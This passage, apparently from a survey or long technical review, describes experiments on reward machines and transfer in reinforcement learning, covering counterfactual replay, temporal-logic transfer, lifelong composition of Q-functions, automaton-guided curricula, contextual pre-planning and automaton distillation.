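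The "water world" tests whether the results hold in a continuous environment. Coloured balls bounce around a box, and the agent has to touch them in a given order, in some tasks without touching any other colour in between. There were ten tasks and ten maps, with two runs per map, and each agent learned all the tasks together using deep Q-networks. CRM performed best, and HRM again started faster but settled on worse policies. As mentioned earlier, reward shaping made every method worse in this environment. Although the agents had equal amounts of experience, CRM used more data in each network update. The baseline used 32 stored steps per update, whereas CRM used 32 for each machine state, so some of CRM's lead may come from its larger batches.

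### What joint training leaves untested

CRM and HRM had a larger advantage over the baseline when the agents learned several tasks together. In the gridworlds, much of this is because the baseline learns about each task from a quarter of the episodes when there are four tasks in rotation, and from a tenth when there are ten, whereas CRM learns about every task from every episode. These experiments are good evidence that shared experience speeds up joint learning.

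These experiments provide much less evidence about transfer to a new task, because Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the agent on the same tasks it was trained on and gave it all the machines from the start. The results therefore include no jumpstart or transfer ratio. The researchers also did not directly compare a CRM agent trained on the whole list with CRM agents trained on each task separately, a comparison that would show how much the other tasks contributed. They wrote that it was unclear how to learn a policy that generalises to unseen reward machines.

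Quartey and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing transfer, with an agent that always acts to solve one given task and learns others in the background. Their system creates the other tasks by replacing objects in the given task's formula with similar ones. To judge similarity, one language model writes a description of each object and another turns the descriptions into vectors. Comparing these vectors distinguishes a kitchen cabinet from a bathroom cabinet better than comparing the names alone. In a simulated home where the main task was to prepare food, the agent's experience transferred better to the generated tasks than to random ones, which suggests that sharing works best when tasks require the agent to explore the same places. But the agent was already updating its values for the generated tasks throughout training, so they were not new to it either.

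### When replay helps within a single task

Counterfactual experience can also help with a single task, by sharing what the agent learns among the task's stages. The clearest example comes from the HalfCheetah robot. On its back-and-forth task, CRM reached about 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6. The plain baseline, an off-policy method for continuous actions called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days to compute.

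CRM did much worse on the chain of checkpoints, where the robot received its large reward only at the last one. In the back-and-forth task, a robot that reaches point A while trying to reach B earns an imagined reward, because A is the goal of the other stage. In the chain task, the robot must pass all the other checkpoints to reach the last one, so the real machine is already in its final stage when the robot gets there. Replaying the step in other states therefore produces no reward before the real one. CRM reached the end in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably. HRM, which receives a bonus at every checkpoint, needed fewer than 90 steps.

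Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, found a similar limit when they trained a simulated car on four parking tasks, with 20 runs for each method. CRM handled larger automata well and matched the best methods on two of the tasks, but it added little to plain DDPG when the goal was hard to find. In those cases, more improvement often came from hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as if the agent's end point had been its goal. CRM combined with hindsight replay performed at or near the top on every task, and it was the only method that learned a successful policy on one of the hardest.

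Corazza and colleagues measured the effect of counterfactual updates more precisely by comparing otherwise identical agents with and without them over 50 runs. For agents given the correct automaton from the start, the updates raised the average return over the first 100,000 steps by 3.4 points in the gene therapy task and by 16.2 points in a traffic-light task. The maximum return was 100 in both. Each step updated an average of 2.3 automaton states in the therapy task and 5.7 in the traffic task, which partly explains the difference. Therapy agents soon learned to trigger the patient's recovery and then spent most of their time in the only automaton state with those dynamics, so there were no other states to update.

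The benefit persisted with longer training. After 500,000 steps, the therapy agents had a return of 86.1 with counterfactual updates and 83.7 without them, even though the agents without them had almost stopped improving. The updates helped the agents find a quicker route to recovery. With them, 90 per cent of the final test episodes had reached recovery by step 10, compared with 54 per cent without them.

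Other recent studies extend counterfactual updates beyond ordinary reward machines. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks, so that a task can include timing constraints, and replays each step with different clock values and delays. Agents earned higher returns and finished their tasks sooner in two standard gridworlds, Taxi and Frozen Lake. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on a task that requires counting. An agent whose automaton had a counter learned the task with counterfactual updates but failed with plain Q-learning. An agent whose automaton had a stack, of which it saw only the top item, succeeded without any replay. This suggests that a more compact view of the task can sometimes make replay unnecessary. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) also found that counterfactual updates sped up learning with counting automata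 in a related environment.

Part of the benefit may not require an automaton. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalculates the rewards for stored experience under alternative reward functions and also trains the agent on those. This improved learning even when the agent collected its experience for one fixed objective and was tested only on that objective. Adding the technique to an existing multi-task learner more than doubled its sample efficiency. An automaton's more specific contribution is to determine which rewards are relevant to the task and how its stages follow one another.

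The relevance of rewards mattered more than their number in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026). One agent had to find and remember an invisible path. It succeeded in 16 per cent of tests when rewarded only at the end, and in 75 per cent when also rewarded for progress along the path. Equally frequent rewards for returning to familiar tiles lowered its success rate to 7 per cent. The study did not test CRM, but it suggests that the useful part of counterfactual experience is the feedback on stages the task requires.

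### The cost in computation

CRM saves steps in the environment by doing more work after each one. With a table, it makes one update per machine state, and HRM makes one per edge. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average running times:

| Environment | Training | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | one task | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 16.1 s |
| Office | four tasks | 2.9 s | 32.1 s | 38.6 s |
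| Minecraft-like | one task | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 8.8 min |
| Minecraft-like | ten tasks | 1.3 min | 49.2 min | 62.4 min |
| Water world | one task | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.8 h |
| Water world | ten tasks | 3.1 h | 23.4 h | 37.1 h |
| HalfCheetah | back and forth | 7.7 h | 6.4 h | 5.2 h |
| HalfCheetah | chain | 7.1 h | 7.4 h | 5.7 h |

Running time increases most in joint training, where the agent replays each step in every state of every task. In the Minecraft-like world with ten tasks, CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline. In a fast simulator, the baseline could gather far more experience in that time, so CRM would compare less favourably at equal running time than at equal numbers of steps. The extra computation is easier to justify on a physical robot, where each step is slow and causes wear. The updates can also run in parallel, and for very many tasks Toro Icarte and colleagues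 suggest updating only a random subset of the Q-functions at each step.

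## Experiments in which tasks arrive one after another and old value functions are reused

When tasks arrive one at a time, the agent cannot practise each task in advance, so it has to find old Q-functions that suit the new task and adapt them where they do not fit exactly. An automaton can guide this search by showing which stages of the old and new tasks correspond.

### Matching one timed formula to another

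Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks where timing matters and the agent isn't told the rules. In their main example, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid must reach a green region, stay there for at least 4 time steps and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 steps. It receives a reward of 100 at the end if it succeeded and −10 if it did not. In the target task, the regions are in different places and the robot has to stay for 5 steps.

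The method first infers a formula from experience. During 10,000 episodes of ordinary Q-learning, the robot succeeded 46 times on the source task and 19 times on the target. For each task, a program builds a decision tree that separates these successes from 200 failures. Each node tests whether the robot reached a region in some time interval, remained in it, reached it and then stayed for a while, or kept returning to it. A search procedure chooses the regions and times. The formula must classify at least 95 per cent of the episodes correctly.

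Many formulas can pass that test, so the program also selects for high information gain. If a random trajectory of L steps satisfies a formula with probability P, the formula's information gain is −log P / L, which is zero for a formula that is always true. Without this criterion, the program inferred a yellow region that was far too large, and an agent using the resulting formula did not learn an optimal policy in 2 million episodes.

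For the target task, the program keeps the temporal operators of the source formula and refits only the regions and times. If that fails, it tries two copies of the formula joined by "or", then three, and so on up to a size limit. If no version fits, the program transfers nothing from the source task.

Each formula then becomes a timed automaton, which has clocks as well as states. One clock runs from the start of the episode and another from the robot's arrival in the green region. The Q-function covers the robot's position, the automaton state and the clock readings. The program initialises each value in the target task with the old value for the corresponding automaton state, the nearest clock readings and the position with the most similar offset from the region's centre. For example, a robot two cells left of the new green region starts with the values learned two cells left of the old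 one. These values are approximate because the timings and the distances to the grid's edges have changed.

Over ten runs, Q-learning with a memory of the last five states took an average of 834,590 episodes to reach an optimal policy on the target task. An agent with the inferred automaton took 13,850, and one that also started from the copied Q-function took 2,220. Copying the Q-function made learning about 6 times faster. The 60-fold gain from the automaton is harder to interpret, because the automaton both supplies memory that the five-state history lacks and takes its structure from the source task. Xu and Topcu did not test an agent that inferred the target formula without using the source task.

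These counts leave out the 10,000 episodes of data collection on the target task. Including them gives 12,220 episodes against 23,850, a factor of about 2, and counting source training would reduce the advantage further. The method also needs some early successes to learn from, so it cannot help with a task that the agent never completes by chance.

In a second experiment, the robot received 100 for each step in a green region, but failed with a penalty of 800 if it did not return to a blue region in time. The source task was a 5 by 5 grid with one blue region and a limit of 8 steps between visits. The target was a 7 by 7 grid with two blue regions, and the robot had to keep returning to the same one at least every 10 steps. The program inferred all the blue regions exactly, joining the two in the target with an "or". Copying the Q-function cut the time to a first reward above 1,000 from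 1,540 episodes to 610, but the agents with and without the copy both needed about 6,000 episodes to reach an optimal policy.

### A memory that grows with each task

Xu and Topcu match one whole task with another, whereas Zheng and colleagues break each task into parts and keep the parts for later. Their method, lifelong reinforcement learning with sequential LTL and reward machines (LSRM), stores a single reward machine, a list of learned formulas and one Q-function per machine state.

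The formulas use the added operator "then". "φ then ψ" holds if ψ is true of everything that comes after the step at which φ is first satisfied. "Then" distributes over "and" on both sides:

- φ₁ then (φ₂ and φ₃) = (φ₁ then φ₂) and (φ₁ then φ₃)
- (φ₁ and φ₂) then φ₃ = (φ₁ then φ₃) and (φ₂ then φ₃)

The same laws hold with "or" in place of "and". Zheng and colleagues state them for all formulas, but the second law and its "or" version fail if φ₃ has to hold at the next step. For example, if a, b and c occur in that order, c comes immediately after the agent has completed "eventually a and eventually b" but not immediately after a. The tasks in their experiments avoid this problem because the last part can happen at any later time.

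LSRM handles a new task in four steps:

1. It rewrites the task using these laws and chooses the version with the fewest unlearned parts.
2. It adds the formula to the machine as a new state, progresses it through every label and splits off the first half of every "then". It repeats this with the resulting formulas until no new ones appear.
3. It gives each new state an initial Q-function. If the formula joins two others with "and", "or" or "then", LSRM combines their Q-functions, breaking them down further if they are also unlearned. A formula that it can neither find in memory nor split starts with random values.
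4. It trains with QRM and adds the new formulas to the learned list.

Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of combining two Q-functions. The average rule takes the mean of the two values for each action. The maximum rule copies all the action values at each environment state from the function whose best action value is higher there. The left and right rules copy the first and second functions, respectively, unchanged.

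### From "coffee and mail" to "coffee or mail"

Zheng and colleagues motivate LSRM with an agent that can deliver both coffee and mail to the office and now has to deliver either coffee or mail. They did not run this pair of tasks, but the method's steps are easy to work through by hand for this example. Let C, M and O stand for "eventually coffee", "eventually mail" and "eventually office".

The old task is "(C and M) then O". Splitting off its first half gives "C and M". Progressing the task through "coffee" gives "M then O", and progressing it through "mail" gives "C then O". Further steps add "C", "M" and "O", so the machine has seven non-terminal states, and the agent has a Q-function for each.

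The new task can be written as "(C or M) then O" or as "(C then O) or (M then O)". LSRM chooses the second form because both of its parts are already in memory, whereas "C or M" in the first has not been learned. After the agent picks up coffee, the formula becomes "O or (M then O)", which is equivalent to O because delivering mail also requires reaching the office. If the program detects this equivalence, the new task adds only one state to the machine.

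Suppose the agent is 3 steps from the coffee and 5 steps from the mail, and the office is 4 steps from the coffee and 6 steps from the mail. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, delivering coffee is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and delivering mail is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The maximum rule copies the coffee values, so the agent heads for the coffee. If moves never fail and the old values are accurate, this is already the best policy, and the agent needs no training on the new task. If moves can fail, a route that keeps both options open may be better, and neither old Q-function accounts for that.

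The reverse direction, from separate deliveries to "coffee and mail", is harder. An action that is best for both deliveries also has the highest average value, but if the coffee and mail lie in different directions, the average may not favour the shortest round trip. For "then", the left rule would also start "C then O" with the values for C, giving the agent's position in the example an initial value of 0.9² = 0.81 instead of 0.53. With only one coffee station, these values still rank the actions correctly, but the agent may try some detours while it corrects the inflated values.

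### What LSRM gained over a machine learned from scratch

Zheng and colleagues tested LSRM in the office gridworld and the Minecraft-like world, averaging over 20 runs. They compared it with QRM agents that learned the target tasks from scratch, with and without reward shaping. These agents also had reward machines, so the comparison is much fairer to the baseline than one with a flat reward. They report learning curves of the steps needed to complete a task, but no overall speed-up figure.

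The average rule worked best for "and", the maximum rule for "or" and the left rule for "then". Every rule beat both baselines by a large margin except, in the office, the right rule for "then", which starts the agent with values for the wrong stage. The agent learned to make a bed faster when the task was rewritten as "(make a plank and collect grass) then workbench" than when it was rewritten in a form that includes the workbench twice.

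In the lifelong experiments, the agents learned two new tasks per phase. The office had three phases of 30,000 steps, and the Minecraft-like world had five phases of 400,000. LSRM had nothing to reuse in the first phase, but with the best rules it beat both baselines in every later phase reported. With the worst rules it did slightly worse but still beat plain QRM. The choice of rules may have made little difference because the rules affect only new machine states. A state already learned, such as "eventually office", keeps its Q-function whichever rule is in use. Zheng and colleagues did not test an agent that kept those Q-functions but started all the others from scratch, which would have shown how much the composition rules add.

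The conditions favoured reuse. The worlds were small enough for Q-tables, the map stayed the same from phase to phase, and the hand-written labelling function was error-free. A learned route to the office therefore stayed correct for every later task.

### Curricula guided by automata

A curriculum applies sequential transfer to a single hard task by having the agent learn easier versions first. *Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) generates these versions from the task's automaton. The paper's main task is to collect two trees and a rock and then craft a pogo stick, which takes about 100 million steps to learn from scratch. The method, AGCL, creates tasks that end at each automaton state on the way to the goal, for example on a smaller grid or with fewer objects. The neural network trained on one task provides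 the initial weights for the next.

AGCL chooses the curriculum with the lowest average "jump score", which measures how much closer each task is to the target than the one before. Each jump score is the difference between two similarity scores, so the similarity scores of the intermediate tasks cancel when the jumps are added up. The average therefore depends only on the first task, the last task and the length of the curriculum, and cannot identify the best tasks in between. A second version of AGCL merges several good curricula into a graph, so that a task can combine value functions from more than one predecessor.

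Both versions learned faster than five baselines, including QRM, over ten trials. Shukla and colleagues included the steps spent on the curriculum in the training total, so this is stronger evidence of a net saving than most transfer results. The graph version reached a successful policy in 2.5 million steps even when its description of the environment was noisy. AGCL also learned fastest in two simulated robot tasks. However, it requires a list of the environment's adjustable features and a way to create new tasks from them.

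*Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu and Topcu, 2023) keeps the reward machine fixed and varies the layout. In one task, an agent on a 40-by-40 grid passes a door, collects a key, opens another door and reaches a goal. Training starts with easy door positions and gradually shifts to the target positions, at a pace that depends on the agent's returns. A hand-written mapping specifies which positions affect each machine transition, so a reward for passing the first door does not influence where the algorithm places the second. The mapping made the curriculum far more consistent and reduced the variance in the average position of the first door from 0.206 to 0.004.

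The most informative baseline used the same machine but trained on the target layouts from the start. It led early in the two-door task, but the guided agent overtook it. On a simulated swimmer that had to visit two flags, both reached a median success rate of 100 per cent, but the guided agent got there faster. The curriculum helped most on a running robot that had to visit three flags and double back on the way, where the baseline failed and the guided agent succeeded in every run.

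Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a different task format. A temporal behaviour tree has formulas at its leaves and joins them with operators such as sequence and repetition. Their method trains one policy on the leaves first and then on larger and larger parts of the tree. Its reward measures how close the agent is to satisfying the current part. These are the average success rates over 20 runs of 2 million steps:

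| Task | Tree curriculum | Same kind of reward, no curriculum | AGCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: two goals in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gridworld: patrol | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Gridworld: reach a goal, avoid hazards | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Continuous world: reach a goal, avoid hazards | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The curriculum did not help with the ordering and patrol tasks, where the detailed reward was enough. It helped when the task required balancing reaching a goal against staying safe, because the agent could learn to reach the goal before the safety rule applied. AGCL's poor results suggest that its advantage in the original experiments may not extend to other environments, although its reward here was also much less informative than the one in the other two columns.

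### Growth and forgetting

A memory like LSRM's can become very large. A reward machine that tracks which of n items the agent has collected, in any order, needs a state for each of the 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 states for ten items. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) addresses this with "coupled" reward machines, in which the agent is in several states at once, one for each remaining subtask. The agent learns one policy per subtask and a higher-level policy for choosing the order.

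LSRM's separate Q-tables also protect old skills, since training on one formula does not overwrite the values for another. A single neural network lacks this protection. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents without automata on four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. Training on perpendicular parking slightly improved diagonal parking before the agents had practiced it, but two of the algorithms lost earlier skills as they learned new ones. Another kept its skills only while its replay buffer held enough experience from the old tasks. A reward machine could label that stored experience by stage, but it would not by itself stop a shared network from forgetting.

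## Deep reinforcement learning experiments that measure both gains and losses from transfer

Training a neural network on earlier tasks can hurt as well as help its performance on new ones. Azran and colleagues measured both effects on seven families of gridworld tasks. They reported jumpstart, time to threshold and transfer ratio for their method, which plans on the reward machine, and for several agents with less information. Their method benefited from transfer in all seven families, usually by a modest amount. The agent without a reward machine did worse after transfer in six of them.

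### Planning on the machine first

Azran and colleagues call their method contextual pre-planning (C-PREP). It requires a generator that builds a reward machine for any task in the family, with the same propositions in every machine. They assume that someone supplies this generator. For each task, C-PREP works as follows:

1. It builds the task's reward machine.
2. It solves the machine by value iteration, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do for reward shaping, which gives each machine state u a value V(u).
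3. At every step, it looks up the best label for the current machine state and gives it to the network as an extra input. This tells the network which event should come next.
4. It replaces the environment's reward with the machine's reward plus a potential-based shaping term computed from V.

On the coffee task, the extra input would be "coffee" until the agent has some and "office" after that. On the mail task, it would be "mail" and then "office", so the network receives the same instruction in the last stage of both tasks. The shaping has the opposite sign from that of Toro Icarte and colleagues. With γ = 0.9, waiting without coffee gives a shaping reward of −0.09, and breaking a decoration gives −0.9 or −1 instead of +0.9 or +1.

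The plan does not account for distances on the map. If the agent has to deliver both coffee and mail, delivering either one first has the same value in the reward machine, so C-PREP picks the order at random even if the mail is much closer.

### Seven families of tasks

All the maps were 6 by 6 grids, and the environment gave a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise. The agents were deep Q-networks with two hidden layers. There were four environments:

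- *Grid navigation*: go to one destination and signal arrival.
- *Multiple points of interest*: visit several destinations in any order.
- *Pick-up and drop-off*: collect passengers and take them to their destinations.
- *Ordered navigation*: visit several destinations in a given order.

Each of the first three environments had two families of tasks, one in which the locations of passengers and destinations differed and one in which the walls differed. The ordered navigation tasks differed only in the order.

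No target task appeared among the source tasks. The agents usually trained on 100 source tasks and 200 target tasks when locations varied, and on 250 and 500 when walls varied. Grid navigation has only 36 possible destinations, so that family had 8 source tasks and 16 target tasks. Training lasted four million steps on each set, and Azran and colleagues repeated everything with five random seeds. They tuned the learning settings for the agent without a reward machine and used the same settings for all the other agents, so the tuning did not favour C-PREP.

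That agent received a plain description of the task, which gave the coordinates of passengers and destinations, a list of walls, or the order of the stops. In principle, this is all the information it needs. Other agents also received the shaped rewards, with or without the current label.

### Results on the pick-up task

Pick-up and drop-off was the hardest of the environments with two families. In the table, "time" is the average time to threshold as a percentage of target training, and a score of about 98 means the agent learned almost nothing.

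| Input in addition to the plain description | Locations vary: time | Jumpstart | Transfer ratio | Walls vary: time | Jumpstart | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97 | 0.02 | −1.00 | 86 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| shaping | 95 | 0.03 | −0.99 | 54 | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| next event | 95 | 0.04 | −0.99 | 86 | 0.13 | −0.99 |
| shaping and current label | 38 | 0.34 | −0.14 | 38 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
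| shaping and next event (C-PREP) | 22 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

C-PREP cut the average time by 42.31 per cent when locations varied and by 22.84 per cent when walls varied, compared with the next-best agent, which had shaping and the current label. Azran and colleagues report jumpstart improvements of 11.86 and 36.5 per cent. In the text, they attribute the larger improvement to varying locations, but their results table shows that it belongs to varying walls.

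C-PREP cut the time by 78 per cent and 66 per cent compared with an agent given only the plain description. These figures overstate the machine's value, because source training had harmed the plain agent, whose transfer ratios were close to −1.

Results also varied widely between seeds. When walls varied, the times for C-PREP and the next-best agent differed by only 9 points, with standard deviations of 24 and 25 points, so five runs are too few to tell which agent is faster. The evidence is somewhat better for varying locations, where the difference was 16 points and the standard deviations were 7 and 23.

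When locations varied, C-PREP needed both of its components, the shaping and the next event. Adding either one alone left the transfer ratio at −0.99, while adding both raised it to 0.14. An agent that is given the next event but rewarded only for finishing the whole task gets little feedback on what the instruction means. When walls varied, the shaping alone removed most of the loss.

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, found a similar pattern when they trained one network on up to ten gridworld tasks at once. Each reward machine state came with a short written instruction, which the network received as a vector. When the network had the instructions but no machine rewards, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. With the rewards but no instructions, it learned several tasks but struggled because it had no information about which subgoal was active.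 With both, it kept a high success rate on all ten tasks. This supports combining the two, although the experiment used only three seeds and did not measure negative transfer.

### Where the gains shrank or turned negative

With the plain description alone, the transfer ratio was negative in six of the seven families. In the seventh, ordered navigation, the agent learned nothing with or without source training. C-PREP had a positive ratio in all seven families, but it was large only in ordered navigation, at 0.69. In the other six, it was between 0.06 and 0.21.

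An agent with a higher ratio can still learn the target task more slowly. On the tasks with multiple points of interest and varying locations, the agent with shaping alone had a ratio of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for C-PREP. However, it needed 45 per cent of target training to reach the average threshold, while C-PREP needed 18 per cent. The agent with shaping alone probably also learned more slowly from scratch, which left more for transfer to improve.

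The three agents with shaping barely differed on the easiest tasks, grid navigation with varying destinations. Each took between 6.2 and 6.4 per cent of target training, and C-PREP was marginally the slowest. Each of these tasks has only one destination, so telling the network what comes next adds little.

C-PREP's lead also depended on the number of source tasks. When Azran and colleagues doubled that number, the ratio for shaping alone on the pick-up task with varying locations rose from −0.99 to 0.61, though with a standard deviation of 0.64. The next-best agent's average time fell to 13 per cent of target training, compared with 12 per cent for C-PREP. The plain agent still had a ratio of −0.98. C-PREP's main advantage may therefore be that it transfers well from fewer source tasks.

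### Machines too coarse to distinguish tasks

C-PREP can also run without the plain description, so that the next event is the network's only information about the task. How well this works depends on the machine's resolution, which is how finely it distinguishes tasks.

In ordered navigation, the machine records the full order of the stops, so no two tasks share a machine. C-PREP did better here without the plain description, with a jumpstart of 0.75 rather than 0.14 and an average time to threshold of 23 rather than 33 per cent of target training. The agents without C-PREP had a jumpstart of zero. Azran and colleagues suggest that the description became irrelevant because it largely repeated what the machine already provided.

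A machine with the same precision for the pick-up task would need a state for every combination of position and passenger status, so it would be about as large as the environment, and solving it would amount to solving the original problem. Azran and colleagues instead grouped neighbouring cells into sectors, with propositions such as "the agent is in sector 3". The resulting machine can guide the agent to the right sector but not to the right cell.

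They estimate that these machines covered about 25 per cent of the tasks in grid navigation and 6 per cent in the other two environments. Sectors of four cells would give roughly these figures, because one machine would represent four destinations, or 16 combinations of pick-up and drop-off points. C-PREP performed at most half as well without the plain description as with it. More training cannot remove this limit, because none of the network's inputs contain the missing information.

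The choice of propositions has the same effect on simpler tasks. In an example from the paper, a robot that has learned to make coffee in a mug must make it in a glass. If the machine has only the proposition "cup", the two tasks look identical. Separate propositions for "mug" and "glass" distinguish them, but adding propositions makes the machine larger and value iteration slower.

### Why a network overfits despite shared symbols

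The earlier proof about equal remainders concerns exact values for each pair of environment state and machine state. A table can store those values separately, but a network has to approximate them all with one set of weights, using whichever inputs predict reward on the source tasks. The instruction "office" means the same thing in every task, but the network may not respond to it the same way when the coordinates or walls change. It may instead memorise what to do in 100 particular layouts. According to *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on a limited number of environments typically produces an overfitted policy, even when the training and test environments come from the same distribution.

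Azran and colleagues found direct evidence of this in a further experiment, where they replaced the plain description with an arbitrary identifier that had one input for each source or target task. Training from scratch was then better than transfer in 60 per cent of runs. In ordered navigation, C-PREP's jumpstart was 0.75 with no description and zero with the identifier, although the network still received the next event, which had been enough for the agent with no description. This is probably because each target task switched on an input that had always been off during source training, so the weights attached to it still had their random initial values.

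The network learned something transferable before it overfitted. On the pick-up task with varying walls, Azran and colleagues tested agents on the target tasks throughout source training. Agents that received identifiers and labels from the reward machine improved sharply on the target tasks during the first 30 per cent of source training, then got worse. Stopping earlier might have preserved some of this gain, but the researchers did not test that and could not explain what the network had learned at the peak.

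An informative task description can also be hard for an agent to use. *PlatoLTL* (2026) argues that adding raw task parameters to the observation works when only the parameters change, but performs worse when the task's structure changes too, because the network then has to learn which parameter belongs to which proposition in the goal. *PlatoLTL* avoids this by putting the parameters into the goal representation. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how agents should use task information. Azran and colleagues left to future work the question of when a representation is guaranteed to improve transfer.

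Using a separate network for each stage of a task is another possible remedy. In *FORM*, Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025) trained agents to visit every yellow checkpoint on a grid and then go to a goal. Their reward machine can refer to "all yellow checkpoints", so the same machine works for any number of them. They trained with two checkpoints and tested transfer to four and six. A single network that received the machine state as an input failed to transfer, while an agent with one network per machine state succeeded.

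How much the second agent gained depended on which networks it retrained. Retraining only the checkpoint network and freezing the one for reaching the goal made learning much faster than starting from scratch. Retraining both gave a decent speed-up with four checkpoints but only a marginal one with six. The faster option requires knowing in advance which stages have changed. The comparison with the single network is not entirely fair, because the separate networks received a list of the checkpoints visited, whereas the single network relied on a recurrent layer to track them.

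### Negative transfer without automata

Losses like these also occur on larger tasks, and between tasks that are each easy to learn alone. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) studied simulated robot arms without automata. Two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, learned from scratch to push an object past a wall within three million steps. After first learning to sweep an object into a hole, both failed completely at the pushing task, even though all their weights could still change.

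Ahn and colleagues ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks. Negative transfer was common and depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm. It was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. Four published remedies for networks that lose their ability to learn did not solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues instead train a fresh network on each new task, then train a second network to imitate it. This prevents negative transfer and preserves old skills, but the fresh network gains nothing from earlier tasks.

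The training procedure can be partly responsible for losses from transfer. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found mostly negative transfer on a sequence of robot-arm tasks and mostly positive transfer on a sequence of Space Invaders tasks. The paper attributes the robot-arm result to the agent discarding its stored experience and resetting its final layer at the start of each task, so that the first new data came from nearly random behaviour. This can cause a loss even when the old and new tasks are the same.

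These studies make the plain agent's losses in the gridworlds less surprising, but they do not show whether a reward machine would have prevented losses on the robot arms. An agent can also guard against such losses without an automaton, by testing whether old knowledge helps before relying on it. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent starts each new task by trying the previous task's network, a policy that combines knowledge from all earlier tasks, and a randomly initialised network. It then continues from whichever performs best in these early trials.

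## Experiments that carry one automaton from a teacher to a student in a new environment

A coffee-delivery robot that moves to a new building can reuse its automaton but not its exact Q-values. Automaton distillation roughly summarizes those values as one number per automaton transition, which a new agent uses as a first estimate. Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in the preprint *Automaton Distillation*, and Nwaorgu, Singireddy and colleagues (2026) published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

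### Averaging the teacher's values

The teacher is a deep Q-network that learns the task in the source environment. It stores each step with the automaton state before and after it. The automaton only tracks progress here, and the environment provides the reward. After training, a program groups the stored steps by automaton state u and label σ, which together determine an automaton transition. It then averages the teacher's Q-values within each group to get Q̄(u, σ).

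Suppose the teacher's building has two coffee stations, 4 and 6 steps from the office, and delivery earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, stepping onto the coffee has a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at the nearer station and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 at the farther one. If the stored steps include both equally often, the average value for the state "no coffee yet" and the label "coffee" is about 0.59.

The second agent, the student, learns in the target environment with a modified target for each update:

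target = β · Q̄(u, σ) + (1 − β) · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′) ]

The part in square brackets is the usual Q-learning target. The teacher's weight is β = 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of times the student has already trained on a step with that automaton transition. The weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 after 693 samples and 0.01 after about 4,600. If the student's only coffee station is 8 steps from the office, the correct value is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. An agent starting from scratch with values of zero would use a target of 0 the first time it found coffee. The student uses 0.59, which is too high but much closer.

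The student counts samples per automaton transition, not per location. Most steps in a gridworld trigger no event, so the count for "no coffee yet, nothing happens" rises fast. If nearly every step in a training batch of 32 is a sample of this transition, the teacher's weight on it halves within about 22 updates, perhaps before the student has seen much of the map. The weight lasts longer for rare events such as finding the coffee, where an early estimate is most useful. Ordinary Q-learning then spreads the value back to nearby cells.

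In a given automaton state, the average is the same for every move that triggers no event, whether the move leads towards the coffee or away from it. The student therefore learns from the teacher roughly how much each event is worth, but has to find the way by itself.

### Why the teacher's weight must vanish

Singireddy and colleagues prove that the tabular version of this rule converges to the optimal Q-values under the following conditions:

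- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The learning rates α lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.
- The teacher's weight β is never negative and goes to zero, and the sum of α(1 − β) is infinite.
- The variance of the rewards is bounded.
- The discount factor is below 1, or it equals 1 and every policy reaches a terminal state with no further cost.

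All of these conditions except the one on β are standard for Q-learning. The proof splits each Q-value into a part from the student's own experience and a part from the teacher. The teacher's averages stay constant while their weight shrinks, so the teacher's part tends to zero.

In the coffee example, a weight fixed at 10 per cent would leave a permanent error. Even if the student had exact values for the rest of the task, its value for picking up coffee would settle at 0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.43 ≈ 0.45 instead of 0.43. An error that small may not matter, but a larger one could change which action the student values most.

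The theorem holds no matter how bad the teacher's averages are. Bad averages, like badly chosen initial Q-values, can therefore delay a tabular student's convergence but not prevent it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not cover neural networks, which all the experiments with this method used.

### The shorter path in the automaton can be the longer one in the world

Distillation from a trained teacher is called *dynamic*. *Static* distillation needs no teacher, because it replaces the teacher's averages with values computed by planning on the automaton alone, much as in the reward shaping of Toro Icarte and colleagues. This planning takes almost no computation.

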